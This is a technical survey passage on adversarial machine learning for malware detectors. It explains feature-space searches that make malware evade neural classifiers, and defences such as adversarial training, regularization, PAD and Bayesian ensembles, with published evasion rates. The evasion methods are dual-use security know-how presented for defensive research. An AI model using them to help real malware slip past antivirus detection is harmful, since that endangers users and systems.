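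Fixed rounding (dFGSM<sup>k</sup> in the paper) applies the same threshold to every feature, typically 0.5. Random rounding (rFGSM<sup>k</sup>) draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) gives the example of a value of 0.7, which becomes 1 with a probability of 70%. In the toy detector, b and c rise at every step until they reach 1, so both searches find [1,1,1]. Their results can differ on a neural network, where the gradient may change sign between steps. A feature that rises for 30 steps and falls for 20 ends at 0.2. Fixed rounding always drops it, but random rounding keeps it one time in five. Random rounding can therefore produce different versions of the same malware even when the model has not changed.

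Both searches enforce the add-only rule only at the end. In the toy detector, they move towards [0,1,1], which is not permitted, and then restore a. This is harmless there because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network, the later gradients may be computed for a vector that is missing some of the program's own features.

The third search (BGA<sup>k</sup>, for bit gradient ascent) can set several features at a time. It sets an absent feature if the derivative of the loss with respect to that feature is at least

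$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2$$

where m is the number of features. This threshold is the root mean square of all the derivatives, so a feature has to matter at least as much as a typical one. At [1,0,0] the derivatives for a, b and c are about −0.11, 0.21 and 0.14, and the threshold is 0.16. Only b passes, which gives [1,1,0]. There the derivatives are three times as large but in the same proportions, so c again falls just short. The search stops at a loss of 0.55, half of the 1.10 that was available.

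The fourth search (BCA<sup>k</sup>, for bit coordinate ascent) changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest derivative. It adds b, then c, and finds [1,1,1]. Both jumping searches can also switch off features they added earlier, and each returns the highest-loss vector it visited.

### Raising the benign output instead

Grosse and colleagues had already published a search that adds one feature at a time. At each step, it computes how the network's benign probability changes with each feature, then adds the absent feature that raises it most. It stops when the network labels the program benign, when no addition would help, or when it has added the maximum number of features, which was 20 in their experiments. They let it add only entries in an Android app's manifest, because each takes a single extra line and doesn't change the app's code.

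On the DREBIN data, about 60% to 80% of the malware that most of Grosse and colleagues' networks had previously caught evaded them after this benign-output search. The researchers tried four defences, including adversarial retraining with 20, 100 or 250 altered vectors and one more pass of training. The gains were small and unreliable. For one network, 100 altered vectors lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to 79%. For another, the rate fell at best from 69% to 68%. Grosse and colleagues noted that they had run only one round, and that retraining should ideally continue with new examples against each new network. They called Goodfellow's method, which generates examples throughout training, a promising direction for security.

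### The experiment on Windows files

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested that direction on Windows programs. They took malware from the VirusShare collection and benign files from download sites, and checked the labels with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products. A file counted as benign only if no product flagged it, and as malicious only if more than half did, so the data exclude files in between. They used 19,000 files of each kind, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

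Each detector was a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The researchers trained each one for up to 150 passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They trained one network on unaltered files, four with the new searches at 50 steps each, and a sixth with the benign-output search. They then attacked all six with all five searches. The table gives evasion rates in per cent on 3,800 malicious test files, with a row for each training method and a column for each attack.

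| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several at a time | One at a time | Benign output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Several at a time | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One at a time | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
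| Benign output | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Four of the five searches evaded the ordinary network almost every time. Some of the vectors that evaded it may be very strange, because nothing limited the number of added features. Verwer and colleagues remark that an ordinary model may label even a vector of all ones as benign, and that any defence soon learns to reject it.

Every hardened network resisted the search it was trained with, but most failed against another search. The network trained with random rounding did best overall. The paper's own four searches evaded it at most 7.0% of the time, little more than the 5.7% of unaltered malware it missed. But the benign-output search, which was not used in its training, evaded it 35.0% of the time.

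Fixed and random rounding worked equally well as attacks on the ordinary network. Podschwadt and Takabi likewise found on Android data that the choice between them made little difference to an attacker. But the choice of rounding made a large difference in training. The network trained with fixed rounding missed 21.1% of the randomly rounded malware and almost all the malware altered by the benign-output search.

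The next table shows how the networks performed on unaltered files. Its last column gives the blind-spot coverage, explained further below.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) | Missed malware (%) | Blind-spot coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed rounding | 92.0 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Random rounding | 91.3 | 11.8 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Several at a time | 92.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
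| One at a time | 91.6 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Benign output | 90.8 | 4.3 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Random rounding raised the false positive rate by 3.6 percentage points, to 11.8%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the altered malware resembled benign files, so a network that learned to flag it also flagged more benign files. They did not adjust the networks to a common false positive rate, so part of the advantage of random rounding may come from flagging more programs. This cannot explain the whole effect of adversarial training, because the network trained by setting several features at a time had the same false positive rate as the ordinary one, and evasion by fixed rounding still fell from 99.7% to 39.6%.

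The network trained with the benign-output search instead raised fewer false alarms and missed more malware. According to Al-Dujaili and colleagues, this search raises the benign output without regard to the malicious one, so its examples may not be the ones the network is least confident about. That explanation is doubtful if the two outputs sum to 1, since raising one then lowers the other. A more likely reason is that the search, as published, stops as soon as the network classifies the malware as benign, whereas the others keep looking for a higher loss. Its examples would then lie just across the decision boundary and be less useful for training.

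### When a low evasion rate means a failed search

A search can miss an evading vector that exists, so each evasion rate is only a lower bound on how often evasion is possible, and the gap can be large. On the network trained with the search that changes one feature at a time, that search raised evasion only from 7.6% to 7.9%, but the benign-output search reached 98.6%.

This is surprising because both searches choose one feature per step and should rank the features in the same order. If p is the benign output, the loss on malware is −ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to any feature is p's derivative divided by 1 − p, and 1 − p is the same for all features.

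A detail of the published formula may explain the difference. The benign-output search considers only absent features. The other search also considers the malware's own features, and chooses one of them if removing it would raise the loss most. The add-only rule then switches that feature back on, so the vector is unchanged and the next step makes the same choice. In the toy detector, this would happen from the first step if the weight of a were 2.0 instead of 0.8. A network could therefore appear robust just by relying heavily on features that the malware already has. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not discuss this, and their code may differ from the formula. Verwer and colleagues say this second search is weak because it can take hundreds of changes to reach a local maximum, but the benign-output search also adds features one at a time.

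Later attacks also found more evading vectors for networks trained with random rounding. Verwer and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the 2018 experiment, used the same 22,761 features in a competition. Their winning search, GRAMS, visits only binary vectors. It begins by changing the eight features with the largest derivatives. If the loss rises, it keeps the changes and doubles the number of features to change in the next step. Otherwise, it halves the number. It stops when even a single change doesn't help. Two variants add random jumps or restart from vectors that resemble benign files. A network trained with random rounding let through 8.0% of the malware altered by the search used in its training, but 42.4% to 63.6% of the malware altered by the three versions of GRAMS. All of these searches followed the add-only rule, so the original one had missed permitted vectors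 that evade detection.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested the same training method on 23,196 Android apps with 10,000 DREBIN features. With at most 10 changes, their attack evaded the hardened network 51% of the time and an ordinary network 95% of the time. Without a limit on changes, it evaded the hardened network 99% of the time. The hardened network had a false positive rate of 6.45%, about twice the ordinary network's 3.13%. The attack's rounding step can switch features off as well as on, so the test may have allowed a wider range of changes than the add-only attacks on Windows files.

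They also found that rounding can greatly affect an attack's success, contrary to the result on simpler attacks. They took an existing attack that makes many small fractional changes and rounded its output in three ways. The attack evaded the hardened network at most 26% of the time with fixed or random rounding, but 68% of the time with their own rule, which applies the largest changes first and tests the detector after each one.

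Newer training methods also search differently. *PAD* (2023) computes three candidate moves at each step and uses a scoring rule to choose between them. The first puts the whole step into the feature with the steepest gradient, the second spreads it in proportion to the gradient, and the third moves every feature equally. The first resembles the one-at-a-time search, and the third resembles the rounding searches of 2018. To reduce the computation needed for the search, *DeepTrust* adapts a faster form of adversarial training to binary features. It accumulates whole changes, from 0 to 1 or back, in a vector that starts at zero.

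### Counting the vectors seen in training

Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted a way to judge robustness during training, without running a set of attacks. They call a region with no training examples, where the decision boundary is therefore inaccurate, a blind spot. Their blind-spot coverage for a search A is

$$\mathcal{N}_{BS}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{y\,|S_A^*(x)|}{2^{\,m-x^T\mathbf{1}}}\right]$$

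The numerator counts the adversarial versions of x that the search produces during training, and the denominator counts all permitted versions. The label y is 0 for benign files, so only malware contributes. A search that returns one version per pass produces at most 150 versions of a file, a negligible share of the add-only set. Taken literally, the coverage is therefore practically zero for every search and cannot be used to compare them.

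The figures in the table are a different ratio, the number of distinct malware vectors that appeared during training divided by the number of original malware files. The researchers counted the vectors with a Bloom filter, a compact record in which a new vector is occasionally identified as already seen, but never the reverse. Ordinary training has a coverage of 1.0 by construction. Random rounding reached 4.0, or roughly 45,600 distinct vectors from 11,400 training files. It could have produced up to 1.7 million over 150 passes, so it must have returned the same vectors very often.

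Coverage rises with robustness in this experiment. Random rounding had the highest coverage and the lowest evasion rates, while the one-at-a-time search had the same coverage as ordinary training and hardly any effect on the other attacks. But this is a correlation across six networks on one dataset, and the searches differ in more than the variety of their vectors. Coverage also counts harmless and damaging alterations equally. Adding features at random would produce a new vector almost every time, and so a very high coverage, but training with random noise gave little or no protection in Goodfellow's experiments on digits. Al-Dujaili and colleagues point out that coverage does not measure where the altered vectors lie relative to benign files, so it cannot predict false positives. It is more useful as a warning, because a coverage near 1 means that the search has added almost no variety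 to the training data.

### Looking at the loss around a hardened model

In a follow-up paper, *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) asked whether plots of the same networks show which ones are robust. One plot tracks the loss on a single malware file during the search. Against the network trained with random rounding, the search raised the loss, but too little for its changes to survive rounding, so it ended back at the original vector. This may be one reason coverage stayed so far below its maximum. It also means that the evasion rate of 5.9% is so low partly because the search had stopped producing changes.

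Another plot shows the loss landscape, or how the loss varies as the network's parameters move away from their trained values. For ordinary networks, researchers have associated flat landscapes with good performance on new data. Huang and colleagues found that the three more robust hardened networks also had flat landscapes, even when the data included malware altered by all four searches. The weak one-at-a-time network was hard to distinguish from these three when the only altered malware came from its own search. Huang and colleagues describe a small bump in its landscape in the text but call the landscape flat in a caption. A developer who knows only one search would therefore learn little from the plot.

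Huang and colleagues concluded that distance from the decision boundary goes with robustness more closely than flatness does. They projected the vectors onto a two-dimensional map and marked the regions that each network classified as benign. Close to the boundary they saw one altered malware vector for the random-rounding network, about three for the network trained by setting several features at a time, and about seven for the fixed-rounding network. For the one-at-a-time network, altered malware lay inside the benign region. However, these are small counts read from a projection, and the ranking of the networks comes from the same four searches.

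## How the training loss is changed for malware

In adversarial training, an attack alters malware feature vectors, and the loss determines how much weight they get relative to the ordinary task of separating malware from benign software. In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, the attack alters inputs of every class, and the loss is computed only on the altered versions. Malware researchers have changed both which classes are altered and which inputs the loss includes. Some have also trained a second model alongside the detector, or trained several detectors together.

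### Worst-case loss on malware, ordinary loss on benign files

Al-Dujaili and colleagues alter only the malware in each training batch. Their loss is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\;\max_{\bar{x}^{(i)}\in S(x^{(i)})}L(\theta,\bar{x}^{(i)},1)\;+\sum_{i=r+1}^{s}L(\theta,x^{(i)},0)\right]$$

A batch has s files, of which the first r are malware (label 1) and the rest are benign (label 0). The feature vector of file i is x⁽ⁱ⁾, and x̄⁽ⁱ⁾ is an altered version of that vector from its perturbation set S. As before, θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss on one vector. The sum on the left adds the highest loss each malicious file can reach, and the sum on the right adds the ordinary loss on the benign files.

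Suppose the toy detector, with malware probability σ(1.0 + 0.8a − 1.5b − 1.0c), is trained on a batch of two files, the malware [1,0,0] and a benign file [0,1,0]. Ordinary training averages their losses, 0.15 and 0.47, to get 0.31. The one-sided loss replaces the malware's 0.15 with 1.10, its loss after the attack changes it to [1,1,1], which raises the average to 0.79. If the attack could also add features to the benign file, it would add a, which is typical of malware, and the average would rise to 0.98. The one-sided loss leaves benign files unchanged because their developers have no reason to make them look like malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention one exception, an attacker who alters benign programs to poison the training data, but leave it for future work.

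Al-Dujaili and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem to minimize this loss, since every change in θ may also change which altered vector is the worst. By the theorem, once the search has found the worst vector, the algorithm can hold it fixed and compute the gradient as usual, and a gradient descent step still reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a true maximum and a loss without corners. Neither assumption holds here, because the search is approximate and the network uses ReLU, an activation function with a corner at zero. Training on images had worked well despite both problems, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues expected the same for binary features.

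The one-sided loss has no separate term for unaltered malware. In principle it doesn't need one, because each file's perturbation set includes its original feature vector, so the loss on the original file is never higher than the worst-case loss.

Benign files have no such protection. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine benign files and one malicious file share the same feature vector. The average loss on them is lowest when the detector gives this vector a malware probability of 0.1. If the training attack turns 20 other malware vectors into this one, malware accounts for 21 of the 30 examples, the probability that minimizes the loss rises to 0.7, and the detector flags all nine benign files. The attack never moves benign vectors towards the malware, so nothing offsets this shift towards predicting malware.

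Experiments show this shift on both Windows and Android. On Windows, random rounding raised the false positive rate from 8.2% to 11.8%. On Android, *PAD* hardened a network with a similar rounding attack. On DREBIN, the hardened network missed 2.4% of unaltered malware, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary network, but the false positive rate rose from 0.45% to 3.43%. With about 8,500 benign apps in the test set, that is roughly 290 false alarms instead of 38. On Malscan, which has equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, the false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. *PAD* attributes the increase partly to altering only malware.

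A developer could raise the detection threshold until the false positive rate returns to its old level, but altered malware with scores between the two thresholds would then go undetected. Neither experiment's results include robust accuracy at the raised threshold. Erdemir and colleagues soften the loss by leaving 10% of the malware unaltered, which is meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary malware but does not directly improve accuracy on benign files.

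Herzog and colleagues' detector needs no inner maximization because its score cannot fall when an attacker adds features. If attackers can only add features, the original malware is already the worst case, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. However, *PAD* notes that detectors of this type resist either added or removed features but not a mixture of both, and that they tend to lose a notable amount of accuracy.

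### Adding the worst-case loss to the ordinary loss

Another way to protect performance on unaltered files is to keep all of them in the loss and add the altered versions as an extra term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

The weight β sets how much the altered version x′ counts in the loss. At β = 0 this is ordinary training, and a large β brings it close to the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Li, Li and colleagues added the two terms without a weight, which amounts to β = 1, in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) and kept this form in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020). *PAD* writes the weight explicitly and applies the extra term only to malware. One of the networks in its comparison needed a weight as low as 0.01,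 because a large weight made it much less accurate on unaltered apps.

The formula requires a perturbation set, and a defender may not know what attackers can change. Li and colleagues propose *adversarial regularization* for this situation. The training attack makes small changes to any features, whether or not a working program could have the resulting vector. For a small budget η, the effect is approximately

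$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\eta\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_*$$

The last factor measures how steeply the loss changes around x. The star marks the dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if every feature may move by up to η. Training therefore penalizes steep slopes around the training examples, so small changes of any kind have little effect on the detector's output.

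In the toy detector, this approximation is close for small changes but poor for whole-unit ones. At [1,0,0], the absolute values of the gradient sum to about 0.47. If each feature may move by 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise from 0.153 to 0.200, and the true value is 0.207. But a binary feature has to change by a whole unit. For switching on b, the same kind of estimate gives a loss of 0.37, while the true loss is 0.55. Penalizing the slope at the original vector therefore gives little assurance about the loss after several such changes.

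Li and colleagues also started the search from several noisy copies of the original malware and kept the result with the highest loss. In each copy, some randomly chosen features are set to their lowest or highest value. They used several starting points because a search that always starts from the original malware may stop at the same local maximum every time.

#### The AICS 2019 challenge

The method won a malware classification challenge that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, ran alongside a 2019 workshop on artificial intelligence for cyber security. Participants received 12,536 training examples and 3,133 test examples of Windows malware, described by 106,428 features that recorded sequences of one, two or three API calls. The organizers had replaced the names of the calls with numbers and had altered some of the test examples by undisclosed methods. The task was to sort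 the examples, all of which were malware, into five types, such as worms and adware.

The score was the harmonic mean of two macro F1 scores, one for unaltered malware and one for altered malware. A macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for the five types, so rare types count as much as common ones. Li and colleagues submitted the combined vote of ten networks, each trained on a random half of the features. They scored 73.6%, the highest of any team.

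After the organizers released the correct labels, Li and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributed. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above, and the figures are macro F1 scores in per cent.

| Method | Unaltered malware | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.9 | 35.0 |
| Adversarial regularization | 88.4 | 49.9 |
| Search starts with up to 10% of features changed at random | 88.5 | 56.2 |
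| Extra copies of malware from the rare types | 88.0 | 58.9 |
| Reduction of all features to 0 or 1 | 87.9 | 59.9 |
| Combined vote of five networks | 88.6 | 63.0 |

Regularization contributed the most, and random starts added another six points. Adding more noise, with up to 20% of the features changed, brought the score on altered malware back down to 51.2%. The whole method barely lowered the score on unaltered malware. But the challenge included no benign files, so it could not measure false alarms, which are the main drawback of hardening a detector.

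Even the best score on altered malware was 25 points below the score on unaltered malware. Overfitting may be part of the reason. On the test set, the loss on altered malware began to rise sharply after about ten passes over the training data, while the loss on unaltered malware stayed nearly flat until about the hundredth pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the network memorized the particular changes made by the attack used in training. A developer who tracked only performance on unaltered files would miss the problem and train for too long.

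#### What regularization misses on Android

Li and colleagues also compared regularization with adversarial training on DREBIN, where they could specify which features an attacker can add or remove. They first removed 12,496 apps from the benign class because at least one antivirus product now flagged them. That left 42,333 benign apps and about 5,600 malicious ones. The table shows each detector's errors on unaltered apps, and then the percentage of 800 altered malware vectors it still caught. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

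| Detector | False positive rate | Missed malware | Benign-output attack | Several features at a time | Imitation of benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| Adversarial regularization | 0.19 | 4.7 | 16.6 | 91.5 | 14.9 |
| Adversarial training | 1.78 | 3.2 | 60.8 | 97.0 | 68.3 |
| Five networks with adversarial training and denoising | 2.46 | 2.5 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 79.8 |

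The mimicry attack copies the features of a benign app as far as the rules allow. Here it tried ten benign apps for each malware sample and kept the most successful result.

The false positive rates are consistent with the explanation based on the one-sided loss. Adversarial training, which altered only malware, raised the rate more than fivefold, while regularization, which altered files of both classes, lowered it slightly but caused the detector to miss more malware. The comparison is imperfect because regularization also made smaller changes to the files.

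Regularization gave little protection against attacks that make a few well-chosen changes or imitate benign apps. Its one good result in the table is misleading. The attack that sets several features at a time left 91.5% of the malware detected when it used the regularized network's own gradients, but only 71.1% when it used a different network's. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so Li and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients useless to the attack without removing the weak spots. A fully informed attacker can also use another network's gradients, so 71.1% is the more realistic figure.

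The last row of the table adds a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a vector from a damaged copy. Li and colleagues trained it on random damage and on adversarial examples, with the loss

$$\|ae(x+\epsilon)-x\|_2^2+\|ae(x')-x\|_2^2$$

where *ae* is the autoencoder, ε is random noise and x′ is the altered vector. The classifier then works on the autoencoder's internal summary of the program, which should vary less under attack. Together with the vote of five networks, this raised detection under the benign-output attack from 60.8% to 91.8%. But the combination also had the highest false positive rate, nearly eight times that of the ordinary network, and it did worse than a single hardened network against some attacks that change many features.

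### PAD: a detector with a second model beside it

Both losses so far depend on a search that may miss the worst vector. Two of the same researchers tried to remove this weakness in *PAD* (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection), which trains the malware detector together with a second model that scores how unusual a vector is. If the score is above a threshold τ and the detector classifies the app as benign, the system returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. Otherwise, the detector's answer stands.

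The joint loss has four terms:

$$\min_{\theta,\vartheta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+G(\vartheta,x)+\beta_1L(\theta,x',1)+\beta_2G(\vartheta,x')\big]$$

The detector has the parameters θ and the loss L, and the second model has the parameters ϑ and the loss G. This second loss is low when the model gives unaltered vectors a low score and altered ones a high score. The first two terms cover the original vector x and the last two its altered version x′, with the weights β₁ and β₂. The training attack chooses the altered version by solving

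$$x'=\underset{\tilde{x}\in[\underline{u},\overline{u}]}{\arg\max}\;\big[L(\theta,\tilde{x},1)-\lambda\,\psi_{\vartheta}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Here ψ is the second model's score, and the bounds u̲ and ū limit each feature. The attack seeks malware that the detector labels benign and the second model scores as normal, and λ balances these aims. The attack does not limit the number of changes. The search favors vectors that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence, a preference that later work disputes.

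#### The convex measure of change

*PAD* measures how far an altered vector lies outside the training data as a whole, whereas most perturbation sets limit its distance from the original vector. The measure is max(0, ψ(x′) − τ), which is zero for about 95% of training examples and grows as a vector becomes more unusual.

The function ψ has to be convex, meaning shaped like a bowl. The researchers use an input-convex neural network, each layer of which combines the previous layer with the original input:

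$$x^{i+1}=\sigma(\vartheta^ix^i+\vartheta_x^ix+b^i)$$

In this formula σ is an activation function, not the logistic function of the toy detector. The weights ϑⁱ on the previous layer may not be negative, while the weights ϑₓⁱ on the input and the constants bⁱ are free. Adding bowls together with positive weights gives another bowl, and so does applying a rising, bowl-shaped activation function. (*PAD* also lists the sigmoid as a possible activation. It is S-shaped, so it would break this argument.)

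A neural network's loss has many peaks, and a gradient search can stop at a low one. The attack therefore subtracts λ times the bowl from the detector's loss, which leaves a single peak if λ is large enough. Suppose the loss has a curvature of at most 2 everywhere and the bowl has a curvature of at least 1. With λ = 3, the difference has a curvature of at most 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so it curves downwards everywhere and every uphill path leads to the same peak.

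#### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Let J be the quantity that the attack maximizes, x* the best possible altered vector and x′ the one found after T steps. *PAD* proves that

$$\frac{J(x^*)-J(x')}{J(x^*)-J(x)}\;\le\;\exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot\frac{\lambda\kappa_{\min}-\kappa_L}{\lambda\kappa_{\max}+\kappa_L}\right)$$

The left side is the share of the possible gain that the search has not yet achieved. On the right, d is the number of features, κ_L is the largest curvature of the detector's loss, and κ_min and κ_max are the smallest and largest curvature of the bowl. The theorem requires that λκ_min exceed κ_L, as it does in the example, and that both models be smooth, so the researchers replaced ReLU with ELU, a similar activation function without the corner.

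The guarantee is very weak at the sizes used in the experiments. The detectors had 10,000 features, and the fraction of curvatures cannot exceed 1, so after 100 steps the right side is at least exp(−0.01), or about 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees at most about 1% of the possible gain. Guaranteeing 90% would take at least 23,000 steps. The search may do far better in practice.

A second theorem shows that, in the outer minimization, the average gradient of the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N passes through the data, down to a remainder caused by the imperfect search. A small gradient means that training has settled, though not necessarily on the best detector. The theorem also does not certify that any particular malware sample is safe from evasion, whereas the methods of Erdemir and colleagues do provide such certification for spammers.

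The researchers checked the single-peak condition by measuring the curvature around 100 examples from each dataset. Most values were near zero, and *PAD* had large negative ones, as intended. On Malscan, some values remained positive, so the condition did not fully hold there.

#### Performance with and without attacks

*PAD* trains with its *stepwise mixture*, the search that picks one of three candidate moves at each step. It rounds the candidates to zeros and ones before comparing them. An older mixture runs three complete attacks separately and keeps the best final result. The table compares networks trained with each mixture, an ordinary network, and a network hardened with a rounding attack. The last three columns give the percentage of altered malware that the system caught when the attacker knew all of its parts.

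| Data and detector | False positive rate | Missed malware | Benign-output attack | Older mixture, run five times | Imitation of 30 benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, ordinary | 0.45 | 3.64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| DREBIN, rounding attack | 3.43 | 2.36 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 66.5 |
| DREBIN, older mixture | 3.11 | 1.73 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| DREBIN, *PAD* | 2.36 | 2.45 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
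| Malscan, ordinary | 2.73 | 1.87 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Malscan, rounding attack | 5.49 | 0.84 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 39.9 |
| Malscan, older mixture | 8.84 | 0.39 | 77.3 | 47.1 | 52.5 |
| Malscan, *PAD* | 8.58 | 0.42 | 85.3 | 83.5 | 53.7 |

The best evidence for the design comes from repeating the attack. Running the older mixture five times instead of once lowered detection on DREBIN from 80.6% to 69.6% for the network trained on that mixture, but only from 89.1% to 88.7% for *PAD*, as one would expect if a single run already came close to the only maximum. Five other attacks, which try to fool the two models without letting one aim interfere with the other, did not lower detection at all. That result is less informative, because simpler attacks partly succeeded, so these five evidently missed evading vectors that exist.

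Some of the advantage comes from the "not sure" answer. *PAD* counts an attack as successful only if it fools both models, whereas a single hardened network has no second model to catch what it misses. In practice, somebody has to examine the apps that the system sets aside. The researchers chose τ so that the second model rejected 5% of the validation apps. When they raised this share to 10%, the F1 score on the remaining DREBIN apps fell from 88.6% to 79.5%. They explain that, after training, the second model also gave high scores to ordinary malware, so a stricter threshold mostly removed malware that the detector would have caught.

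The researchers summarize the drawback of *PAD* as a loss of at most 2.16 percentage points of accuracy, but it also raised the false positive rate fivefold on DREBIN and threefold on Malscan, where it flagged more than one benign app in twelve.

Imitation remained effective against every detector. Changing the weight β₁ involves a trade-off between detecting imitating malware and performing well on unaltered apps. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 improved *PAD*'s detection of imitating malware on DREBIN from 74.3% to 85.3% but lowered the F1 score on unaltered apps from 90.4% to 78.1%. Ten more passes of training on such malware had a similar effect.

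The researchers also rebuilt nearly all the test malware as altered Android apps. In a sample of 100 DREBIN apps, 80 ran normally before alteration and 65 to 68 did afterwards. Against the altered apps, *PAD* did about as well as Microsoft's scanner, better than those of McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, and worse than those of Avira and ESET. The comparison disadvantages *PAD* because the attackers knew its features but not those of the commercial products.

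### A Bayesian loss for several networks

Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, train several networks together and average their predictions. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the possible values of its weights, rather than one value for each weight, and this distribution reflects how well the data determine those values. Computing the distribution exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Doan and colleagues represent it with n complete networks, which they call particles.

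If the n networks trained independently on the same examples, they might end up with the same weaknesses. The training rule therefore pushes them apart. Network i changes its parameters θᵢ by a small step in the direction opposite to

$$\hat{\phi}(\theta_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}};\theta_j),y\big)-\frac{\gamma}{n}\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\right]$$

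Here f is the network, x_adv an altered vector, y its correct label and ℓ the loss. The kernel k measures how similar two networks are:

$$k(\theta,\theta')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta-\theta'\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical networks, 0.61 for networks at distance h and 0.01 at distance 3h, where h is the current median distance between the networks. The ∇ℓ term makes each network learn from its own errors and, to a lesser degree, from those of similar networks. The γ term pushes each network away from the others, especially those nearby. A larger γ makes the networks more varied but puts less emphasis on reducing the loss.

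The detector's answer is the average of the n malware probabilities. If three networks give an altered file 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.6, and the detector still flags the file at a threshold of 0.5, although one network has failed. An attacker has to fool the average, so the training attack follows the average gradient:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\nabla_x\ell(f(x^t;\theta),y)]\big)\Big)$$

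This is PGD with an average over the networks, and Π keeps every feature within a fixed budget of its original value. Work on images uses the same uniform perturbation set. Doan and colleagues accept that the set includes unrealistic vectors because they regard the feature vectors of altered, working programs as a subset of all altered vectors. Computation grows with the number of networks because every training step needs gradients from all of them.

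#### The risk bound

Doan and colleagues support the method with a bound on the difference between two error rates, or risks. R is the risk on original examples and R_adv the risk on their altered versions:

$$|R_{\text{adv}}-R|\le\tau,\qquad \tau=1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\exp(\mathbb{E}_\theta[r_\theta])\big]$$

$$r_\theta=\sum_c p(c\mid x,\theta)\,\log p(c\mid x_{\text{adv}},\theta)$$

This τ is unrelated to the threshold in *PAD*. The sum runs over the two classes c, and p is the probability a network gives to a class. The quantity r_θ is close to zero when the network confidently gives the same answer before and after the alteration. Suppose a network gives a malware file a 0.99 probability of being malware. Then τ is about 0.12 if the altered version gets 0.9, but about 0.80 if it gets only 0.2, in which case the bound excludes very little.

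The bound limits the difference between the risks, not their size. For example, a detector that confidently labels everything benign has τ = 0 but misses all malware. Training avoids this because its loss also compares the detector's answers with the correct labels. The bound also holds for a single network, so it supports adversarial training in general more than it supports using several networks. It covers only the altered versions the search found for the training data.

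Doan and colleagues assume that the distributions of original and altered data are "sufficiently close". They consider this assumption mild because the changes made in adversarial learning should not alter how a sample looks or how the samples are distributed. That reasoning comes from images, and it has little support when an attacker deliberately moves malware towards benign software, sometimes by a large amount in feature space.

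#### Results on Windows malware

Doan and colleagues tested the method on SOREL-20M and EMBER. They compared it with a single network of the same design, also trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector caught as the attack was allowed to change each feature more.

| Data and detector | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
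| SOREL-20M, one hardened network | 95.4 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M, Bayesian | 95.5 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 62.9 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| EMBER, one hardened network | 86.9 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| EMBER, Bayesian | 89.2 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 63.1 | 52.6 |

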